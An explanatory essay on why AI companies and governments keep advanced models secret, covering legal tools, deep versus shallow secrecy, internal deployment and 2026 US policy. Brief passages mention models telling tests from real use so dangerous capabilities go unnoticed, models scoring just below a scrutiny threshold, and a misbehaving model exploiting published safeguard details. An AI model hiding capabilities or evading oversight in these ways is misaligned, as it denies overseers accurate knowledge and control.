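# Secrecy around advanced AI: why states and companies keep it, and how it could be used against the public

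## What is kept secret about AI, and from whom

Secrecy around advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means withholding information about the most capable AI systems: which systems exist, what they can do, how their developers built them, and who uses them for what. Companies withhold this information to stay ahead of competitors and to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, while governments do so to protect military and intelligence work.

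Much of this secrecy is meant to protect the public. If anyone could download a model that finds flaws in the software of banks and hospitals, extortionists could use it. But the measures that keep out extortionists and foreign spies also keep out legislators, judges, journalists and voters, and the few people with access may want to use the system against everyone else. Whether secrecy protects the public or removes its means of resisting depends on which fact is secret and who does not know it.

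### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve its answers, store what it learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's consent or supervision. Some developers publish their weights, but the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on machines they control and let customers use the models over the internet.

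A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Models lose this status as the technology improves, and some may be free to download within a year.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines external deployment as giving private customers or the public access to a system, and internal deployment as the developer using the system itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves "internal deployment" for systems that only the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes publicly available models, because a company may sell a model and also use it to write the training code for its successor. The wider definition suits the study of secrecy better,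 because a company can hide how it uses a model even when the public knows the model exists.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair its systems and help an army break into an enemy's. Some writers, including Bengio and colleagues, use "dual-use" for research that can do either good or harm. That is a different distinction, because a military use may be defensive and a civilian use may be criminal.

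### What can be secret

In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out that a developer can decide separately whether to share a model's weights, access to the model, knowledge of its capabilities and information about its training, and can share each with a different audience.

The most basic secret is that a model exists, and the next is how capable it is. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that it had a model with gold-medal-level skill at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but it was not going to release the model for months. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* cites this model as an example of a growing class of systems well ahead of anything the public can use. Outsiders knew one thing the model could do but could not test it on anything else. A developer may also be unaware of what its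 own model can do, which to outsiders looks the same as secrecy. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

Weights are a different kind of secret, more like a guarded object than a fact. A company can publish a model's test scores, permitted users and safety rules without revealing any weights, so the need to guard weights doesn't justify hiding the rest. Methods, meaning the data, algorithms and training procedures behind a model, are harder to protect because employees know them. Rivals also don't always need them. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and ordinary access to the stronger model can be enough.

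Companies and governments can also keep secret what a model is used for. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what kinds of task their internal models do, how long the models typically run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. For a government, the corresponding facts would be whether the police or the army uses a system, and on whom.

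The last category is the rules of review, which cover which uses a company forbids, which employees have access, and what they must do when a model misbehaves. Publishing these rules would teach a competitor little about building a model, but Charnock and colleagues see a real risk that a detailed account of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get around them. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outside experts.

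### Who does not know

States and companies keep information about advanced AI from at least five groups, for different reasons. Foreign rivals might put a system to military use, and competitors might copy it. Legislators and courts might restrict it or leak what they learn about it. Staff might take what they know to another company. The public includes all of these people, so anything left unpublished to keep it from a rival is also hidden from citizens.

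Companies keep secrets from most of their own employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI's staff may work only on projects they have specific clearance for, a practice called "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, those working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. This protects methods from theft, but it also reduces the number of people inside the company who could notice a misuse and object.

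Legislators may not learn about an AI system because of how they drafted the law. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes rules that exempt "research" and regulate "deployment" without drawing a clear line between them. A company can then use a system in its daily operations, call the work research, and avoid the obligations that would come with a public launch.

Outsiders can also learn secrets that are still kept from the public. In 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum for OpenAI's employees and gained access to internal secrets. The company told its staff but not the public, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, which draws on a *New York Times* report of July 2024. Until that report, the hacker knew something about OpenAI's security that its customers and most legislators did not. The hacker was a private individual, and the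 account does not show that any government obtained the material, but employees worried that China could get in the same way. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) describes a similar case with the atomic bomb. Harry Truman heard of the project only on becoming president, while Stalin probably knew of it through the spy Klaus Fuchs before Truman told him.

### The legal means

Four legal instruments do most of the work, and each shuts out a different set of people.

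A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people it has cleared, usually after a background check. Officials and contractors who disclose classified material can go to prison. According to Shapin, US officials made 53,425 new classification decisions in 2015, and marked new documents as classified 52.8 million times because they contained material that was already classified. An AI company normally comes under these rules when it works for the government, and its cleared employees may then be unable to tell their colleagues what a model is doing.

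Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. In the United States, the owner must take reasonable steps to guard the information, and its value must come from others not generally knowing it. The protection has no fixed term, whereas a patent expires and requires the inventor to publish the invention. The law covers theft and breach of confidence, but a competitor who independently works out the same training method does not violate it. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* mentions that prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets. According to Shapin, commercial secrets protect profits, while the official reason for state secrets is the welfare of the nation.

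A confidentiality agreement binds only those who sign it. Employers use such agreements to stop staff from disclosing information, but companies can also use them to share information with outsiders. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers share sensitive information, such as how much computing power goes to internal models, with third parties who have promised to keep it confidential. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already shared internal documents with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, for a review of the risk of sabotage by its models.

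Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country can count as an export. The controls are meant to exclude foreign rivals and do not in themselves stop a company from informing American voters. But published information generally falls outside the controls, so a company that wants to keep a technology from foreigners cannot publish it for voters either.

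### Deep and shallow secrets

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) further distinguishes secrets by whether outsiders know they exist. The law professor David Pozen took this distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied it in 1988 to disputes between private parties. Suppose a manager holds a closed meeting about an employee's performance. The discussion is a shallow secret if the employee knows about the meeting but not what was said, and a deep secret if she has no idea that the meeting took place.

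Pozen calls a government secret deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence how the group uses the information. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding something relevant and can partly estimate what it is. Most secrets fall between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know, and when they find out. The sort of person matters because a few government lawyers who hear of an illegal assassination plot may try to stop it, whereas a larger number of intelligence officers would not. Timing matters because people who learn of an act afterward cannot influence it.

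A company can keep a model's existence secret by using it internally without announcing it. In a restricted release, the company makes the model's existence public but gives access only to chosen users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

| Pozen's measure | Unannounced internal model | Announced model that few may use |
|---|---|---|
| How many know | Part of the company's staff | Anyone who follows the news |
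| What sorts of people | Engineers and managers with one employer and similar interests | Also outside users, competitors, officials and journalists |
| How much they know | Outsiders can at most guess that some such model exists | Outsiders know its name and the test results its developer publishes, but not its weights or methods |
| When they know | After months of internal use, or never | Before general release, though perhaps after long internal use |

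An unannounced model is not always as deep a secret as the table indicates. Pozen warns that a secret's depth depends on how broadly one describes it. During the Second World War, Americans expected their government to conduct secret military research, but they had no reason to suspect it was carrying out radiation experiments on human beings. Today anyone can know in general that AI companies have unreleased models. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have even said they fear that some of these are too unsafe to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). A particular model is still a deep secret if it has an ability that nobody outside the company has thought of, or a use that nobody expects.

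Governments can make secrets shallower without revealing their content. Pozen's example is the American classification system. The president publishes an order setting out what officials may classify and how, so citizens can argue about the rules even though they never see the documents. California's SB 53 does something comparable for AI by requiring frontier developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from their internal use of models and to submit quarterly summaries. These summaries matter even if the public never sees them, because someone outside the company then knows there is something to ask about.

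There is a case for hiding even the existence of a secret, because admitting that it exists gives away part of it. A company that announces a new ability, for example, tells its rivals that the ability is achievable. Wasil and colleagues add that a developer can always disclose information later but can never take a disclosure back. This is true of the information itself, but what people do with it while it is secret can also be irreversible. If a group uses a hidden system to win an election or break a strike, publication a year later does not restore the choice that others lost.

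Deep secrecy also makes it harder to object in the ordinary ways. Americans can demand government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) observes that it is difficult to request information that one does not know exists. Lawsuits, parliamentary questions and protests are difficult for the same reason.

Pozen was writing about states. A company does not act in citizens' name or spend their taxes, so citizens have a weaker claim to know what it does. But they still have a stake in it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that companies use their best internal systems to speed up research, and so decide privately which products will reach everyone else, and how soon.

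A shallow secret, one whose existence is known, can still do harm. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct. A person who learns that the police use an AI system to choose suspects can ask a court to examine it, but the court may refuse to make the police explain how it works.

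## Why companies keep their strongest systems to themselves

AI companies withhold systems, and information about them, for four main reasons: to stop rivals from copying their methods, to use their best models for their own research, to avoid public alarm or regulation, and to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. One decision can serve all four purposes, so outsiders often cannot tell which ones motivated it.

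### Protecting methods from copying

Finding a better way to train a model can take years of expensive experiments, but a competitor who learns the method can use it almost for free. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described the difficulty this creates for anyone selling an idea. Buyers can't judge what the idea is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose a company discovers how to halve the cost of training and offers the method to a competitor for $1 billion. If the company explains how the method works, the competitor can decline the offer and use it anyway. If the company refuses to explain, the competitor has only the company's word that the method works.

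A confidentiality agreement helps a little, but the competitor may already be working on the same idea, and signing would expose it to a lawsuit if it later used its own results. AI companies mostly get around Arrow's problem by selling what a method produces. Customers can try a chatbot, decide what its answers are worth and pay for them without learning how the company trained it, although a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on those answers, which is called distillation.

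Companies could patent their methods instead of keeping them secret. A patent lets its owner forbid others to use an invention, but the owner has to publish it, and in AI the protection is often not worth the disclosure. Patent offices usually take years to grant a patent, and by then developers may have moved on to a better method. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2014, US courts have struck down many patents on abstract ideas that a computer merely carries out, and some advances in training are close to pure mathematics. Even a valid patent is hard to enforce, because an AI company runs its training methods on its own servers and sells only access to the result. A drug company, by contrast, can buy a competitor's pill and analyse it.

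Publishing research has helped competitors before. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully help develop frontier AI. The most common argument for keeping such models internal, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing them would speed up competitors.

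### Using a model to build the next one

A company that sells its best AI research assistant to everyone also sells it to its rivals' engineers. Serving customers also takes up chips that could be running experiments. The shortage of computing power came up in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues. A former researcher at a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, a company would have to charge customers ten times its computing costs before selling became the better use of its chips.

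Stix and colleagues add that a company could go from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They think the income from selling access might then look small, and that the leading company could extend its lead. They also cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $40 million while answering a single query cost a few cents, which lets a market leader serve many customers cheaply. But this is also a reason to sell access, because once a company has paid for training, each extra customer adds income at little cost. Withholding makes commercial sense only if chips are scarce or the lead is worth more than the sales.

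A simple inequality illustrates the choice. Suppose a company withholds a model for *T* months, which leaves its rivals *L* months further behind than they would otherwise be. Each month of lead is worth *V*. The chips it saves produce research worth *C* a month, and it gives up sales worth *R* a month. Withholding pays if

*L* × *V* + *T* × *C* > *T* × *R*

In an invented example, a company withholds a model for six months and gains two months of lead, each worth $4 billion. Withholding the model also frees chips that produce $0.5 billion of research a month, but the company loses $1.5 billion a month in sales. It gains $8 billion from the lead and $3 billion from the research, or $11 billion in total, against $9 billion in lost sales, so it withholds the model. If it gains only one month of lead, the total gain falls to $7 billion and it should sell.

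The most uncertain quantity is *V*, the value of each month of lead. Executives who believe that the first company to build human-level AI will dominate the economy will set it very high, and will forgo almost any amount of revenue to keep their system private. If they expect rivals to catch up soon anyway, they will prefer to release the system and sell access to it.

A company can also keep its strongest model private and still make money from it. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that companies would train a large model, never release it, and distil it into cheaper models for their customers. A company that did this would keep much of the revenue and most of its lead, while its customers would see a normal series of new products.

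### What an outsider would see during a speed-up

Apollo Research, which published the work of Stix and colleagues, uses a calculation about algorithmic efficiency to show how much internal AI could speed up progress. Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less computing power to reach the same performance. If it improves threefold a year, a training run that needed 900 chips needs 300 a year later. If internal AI raises the yearly improvement to ninefold, the company makes two ordinary years of progress in one, because nine is three times three. More generally, if efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, the same threefold gain takes ln 3 / ln *g* years, which is half a year when *g* is 9.

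The calculation assumes the company can sustain the ninefold rate. It might not, because testing new ideas takes chips as well as researchers, and 11 of the 25 interviewees named computing power as a possible limit on automated research. Greater efficiency also doesn't translate directly into new abilities.

The faster AI improves, the more progress the same release delay hides. The table applies the two rates of progress to a company that releases each model three, six or nine months after building it.

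| Delay before release | Unseen efficiency gain at threefold a year | Unseen efficiency gain at ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 9 months | 2.3-fold | 5.2-fold |

With a six-month delay, outsiders would notice nothing for the first six months, because every model released in that time would predate the speed-up. Public models would then start to improve faster, but outsiders would still be six months behind. If the company also lengthened its delays or released only weaker versions, the public trend might never change.

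*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study for which a team from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that in 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test scores, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times.

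Commentators disagree about how much of this outsiders could have seen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the internal data were decisive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Including the internal models raises the estimate to about 1.9 times the earlier pace. But nostalgebraist answers in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's acceleration is visible in public data too, and that it looks much like OpenAI's in 2024, when OpenAI began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic may have had the same one-time boost a year later.

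If nostalgebraist is right, outsiders could see that Anthropic had sped up but not why. The reason matters because the gains from a one-time improvement in training run out, while AI that helps build better AI might keep accelerating progress. Davidson (2026), a specialist, writes in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised or expected, if METR's findings are taken at face value.

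The public cannot settle the question from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. This is Arrow's problem again, because Anthropic could not let the public judge the evidence without also giving it to competitors.

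### Avoiding alarm and regulation

Companies may also fear what the public and the government would do if they knew. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that once a company has AI that matches the best human experts at every cognitive task, its leaders would hide it for some months while using it to build still more powerful systems. He expects they would fear a public backlash and rivals racing harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear being shut down or slowed down.

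This is a prediction, and direct evidence of the motive is hard to find because companies rarely admit to it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which differ in how they describe AI's effect on the speed of the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

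The difference is small, but it was close to a threshold that Anthropic itself had set. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

None of this proves that Anthropic wanted to avoid alarm. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic also let METR see the private report and publish its main conclusions. A company trying to hide a danger doesn't usually do either. Still, anyone who read only the August report would have come away more confident than Anthropic was.

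### Preventing misuse

Sometimes a company holds a model back because it isn't yet safe to release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and said it spent the time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice, in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024. Fraudsters could use such a system to impersonate a victim's relatives, and OpenAI used the early version to work out safeguards.

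Preventing misuse is the motive the public can most easily share, but it is hard to separate from commercial motives, since a delay for safety testing also gives the company's staff sole use of the model in the meantime. The timing of the release is an unreliable clue to the motive. A company worried about misuse should release the model when its safeguards are ready, and one protecting its lead should release it when a rival catches up. But once a rival sells an equally dangerous model, withholding one's own prevents much less misuse, so a cautious company might also release at that point.

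### How far ahead the internal models are

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. The few known cases mostly fit. The gap for GPT-4 was six months. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Voice Engine is the exception, with a gap of more than a year. But these are only the cases that someone eventually spoke about. The sample excludes models that companies never mention, so the true gaps may be longer.

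Many researchers expect companies to withhold more in future. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question in interviews by Field and colleagues, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and four expected a public release. The other six said it would depend on the company or the government's actions. The sample was small and not random. The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. One author developed the categories alone, and an AI model helped sort the answers into them.

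It is not clear that secrecy has since increased as expected. Anthropic has unreleased models, but it has kept selling advanced ones as AI has become useful in its research. It sells Claude Opus 5.5, for example, and Mowshowitz notes that the company's documentation for that model gives an estimated research speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Companies have become less open even about the models they do sell. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and in the companies covered. The index is also of little use for measuring the gap between internal and public models, because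 it rates companies on products that people can already use.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on pretraining that gave outsiders a rare look at progress inside a company. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Customers see the model only after further training has taught it to follow instructions and solve problems, so improvements in the product may come from either stage.

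OpenAI measured its models by log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text and records the probability the model assigns to the word or word fragment that comes next. The tester repeats this through the whole text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives it 25% scores 1.39.

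In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's tests of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Their loss, which is lower when a model predicts the code better, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the right continuation rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

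*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the perplexity figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ, although almost three years separate the two models. ChatGPT improved a great deal in those years, so the gains must have come almost entirely from the stages of training after pretraining. When pretraining also began to improve quickly, users again saw a better product, but they could not tell from the product that the source of the improvement had changed. OpenAI's figures also include an unreleased model that is further ahead still.

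Outsiders did have hints. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains the jump, since OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this view, OpenAI fixed an old problem and then caught up quickly, which would not require a large contribution from AI researchers. The figures alone don't rule out this explanation.

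The jump may also matter less than it seems. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of AI capability show no similar break. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from longer answers, which a test of prediction does not capture. Before November, though, only people inside OpenAI had the data needed to debate this.

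OpenAI's chief scientist released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledges that the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he judged that shared safety standards were urgent enough to outweigh this. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) remarks that AI companies rarely share such data and says that he is responding in kind. One company's disclosure can therefore make the next one easier, since the second company has already received some information when it gives up its own.

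### Pressures to release

Money is the strongest pressure against secrecy. The need for revenue and investment came up in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues. One start-up founder thought people overestimate the chance of secret models, because AI companies may need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing sales. If a rival releases a comparable model, a company that withholds its own loses customers without gaining much of a lead.

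Investors can remove the pressure to sell if they are willing to wait for returns. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very probably keep every system it builds before then to itself. A large technology company with profits from other businesses could also afford to sell less.

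Customers can be valuable to an AI developer for more than the fees they pay. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that AI companies know far less about other fields than the people who work in them. A drug maker or an engineering firm may find uses for a model that its developer would never think of, which gives the developer a reason to trade with the rest of the economy instead of trying to automate everything itself.

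Secrecy can also make hiring harder. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and a company that forbids them to publish asks them to give that up. Apple announced in 2016 that its AI researchers could publish, after outsiders had blamed its ban for its trouble attracting them. Companies also like to boast to recruits and investors, which they can do without releasing anything. OpenAI, for example, announced its mathematics result months before customers could use the model. Such an announcement reveals that a system exists but gives outsiders no more access to it.

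Finally, employees may leak secret projects. In 2018, leaks exposed two Google projects, and Google employees then protested. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven involved work on military drone footage. Kokotajlo expects leaks to become less likely as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project will then need fewer people who could object.

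## Why governments classify and restrict AI

A government can restrict information about an AI system it neither built nor owns. It may want to keep a capability from adversaries, hide what its own forces can do, or protect computer systems the country depends on. Secrecy also spares officials from explaining themselves to legislators, courts and voters, and this can influence their decisions even though few would give it as a reason.

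A government can deny an adversary a capability by keeping the weights, methods or chips out of its hands, but this helps only until the adversary builds something as good. Governments also conceal capabilities, because an adversary that knows about a system can often defend against it even if it could never copy it. If an army uses an AI model to find a flaw in an enemy's air-defence software, for example, the enemy can repair the flaw once it learns of it.

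Secrecy helps protect a country's own systems mainly by giving defenders time to repair them. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so officials who get it a month before criminals do can have hospitals and banks fix their systems. Officials may also hide how they test such a model, because a developer who knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the level that triggers extra scrutiny.

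### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for state-level secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that the first country to build superintelligence with such systems would gain a decisive military advantage. In his view, American companies were protecting this technology no better than an ordinary start-up protects its software.

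Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of both weights and methods. A rival that stole the weights of an automated AI researcher could start running copies of it at once. But he considered the theft of methods more urgent, because the leading companies were already working out the ideas behind the next generation of models. If those ideas made training ten times more efficient, a rival that stole them could do with 10,000 chips what would otherwise take 100,000.

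He did not expect companies to solve the problem alone. Strict security slows research, so a company that adopts it alone loses ground to its competitors, even if the country would be better off with all of them adopting it. He wanted isolated data centres, vetted staff and help from the intelligence agencies, and he expected the government to take charge of the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028. A secure lead would also give the United States time to slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage.

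Aschenbrenner thought advanced AI would be safer under government control than under a company's chief executive, because the constitution, the courts and the military chain of command restrain the government. But judges and legislators can restrain only what they know about, so his argument works only if they are told about a programme he wanted to keep secret.

Some of what he asked for has happened. OpenAI has limited its employees' access to each other's work, and the government now offers to help companies vet employees and guard data centres. But private companies still build the leading American models and sell access to many of them. A rival can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, without stealing anything.

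### The June order and memorandum

American law gives the government no simple way to make a private company's model secret. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. AI has no equivalent of Restricted Data, the legal category that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 2026 the Trump administration used voluntary agreements, contracts and export controls instead.

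President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. He ordered agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government communications, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

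Trump also ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing these models. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before giving early access to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help officials choose those partners. If the partners then had the model to themselves for another month, everyone else would get it up to two months after the government did.

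The stated purpose is defensive. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the review as an "early look" that would make the government more aware of security risks. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, and its review provisions cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares this approach to the handling of dual-use goods such as sensors and lasers. Early review may uncover dangerous abilities before the public can use them, but a voluntary system misses any developer that declines to take part. Although the review is meant to keep capabilities from adversaries, the briefing warns that federal computers holding sensitive details of many companies' models could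 attract attackers.

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on military and intelligence uses of AI. It directs agencies to buy advanced models faster, to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. So in at least some agencies, soldiers and intelligence officers had worse AI than ordinary customers did. The memorandum also offers companies help against distillation. It makes intelligence on foreign AI a priority, and officials who spy on other countries' AI have good reason to expect those countries to spy on theirs.

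Most of the memorandum's policy is public, but it calls for a classified annex within 90 days (by 3 September). In Pozen's terms, the annex is a shallow secret, because citizens know that the president ordered it but not what it permits.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or substantially alter a military AI system without the government's approval. This protects soldiers from losing a system in battle, but it also means that a company that objected to a secret use could no longer stop it by withdrawing the model. Trump did forbid unlawful surveillance and censorship, and made commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismisses the assurances about rights and privacy as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails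 on AI* (2026). An agency that keeps a contractor despite repeated violations must tell two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not require it to tell Congress.

### The directive against Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control office barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable was the version for the general public, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide within ninety minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) of Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that later sued the government over its AI rules. The group adds that officials had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model.

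Export controls also apply to foreign citizens inside the United States. Online services rarely check their customers' citizenship, so the quickest way to exclude every foreigner is to exclude everyone. As a result, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans' access to the models.

Security experts wrote a letter opposing the directive. Withdrawing a model that finds software flaws takes it away from defenders as well as attackers, and many companies that defend American networks employ foreign nationals. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, thought officials had overreacted to a risk they should have foreseen. In remarks to Politico that PYMNTS reprinted, he blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff, and called the resulting approval system opaque and "almost vibes-based".

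Others suspected that officials were less afraid of the model than eager to punish Anthropic, a view that appears in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The administration had been fighting the company since at least February over its limits on military use of its models, and had tried to designate it a risk to the government's supply chain. The Transformer article also notes that Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, harshly criticizes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. A published standard would at least have let outsiders check whether officials treated Anthropic like any other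 developer.

At first, Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 only for organisations the government had designated as trusted partners. Neither their names nor the selection criteria are public. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Commerce Department lifted all its controls on the two Anthropic models on 30 June.

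Whether OpenAI had a real choice is disputed. The White House said in early July that it had neither approved nor disapproved the company's decision to release a model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). A day later, Axios reported that the administration had approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its most advanced models within ninety minutes, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. Even before the directive, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath had warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the June order relied on broad presidential discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

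### The framework the White House withheld

The administration finished the review framework by its 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. Trump had ordered that the tests and the threshold for covered models be classified, but not the framework. A White House official told reporters that the government would not "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

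Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the text, so even participating companies had to rely largely on memory. Uninvited companies received no official information. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners.

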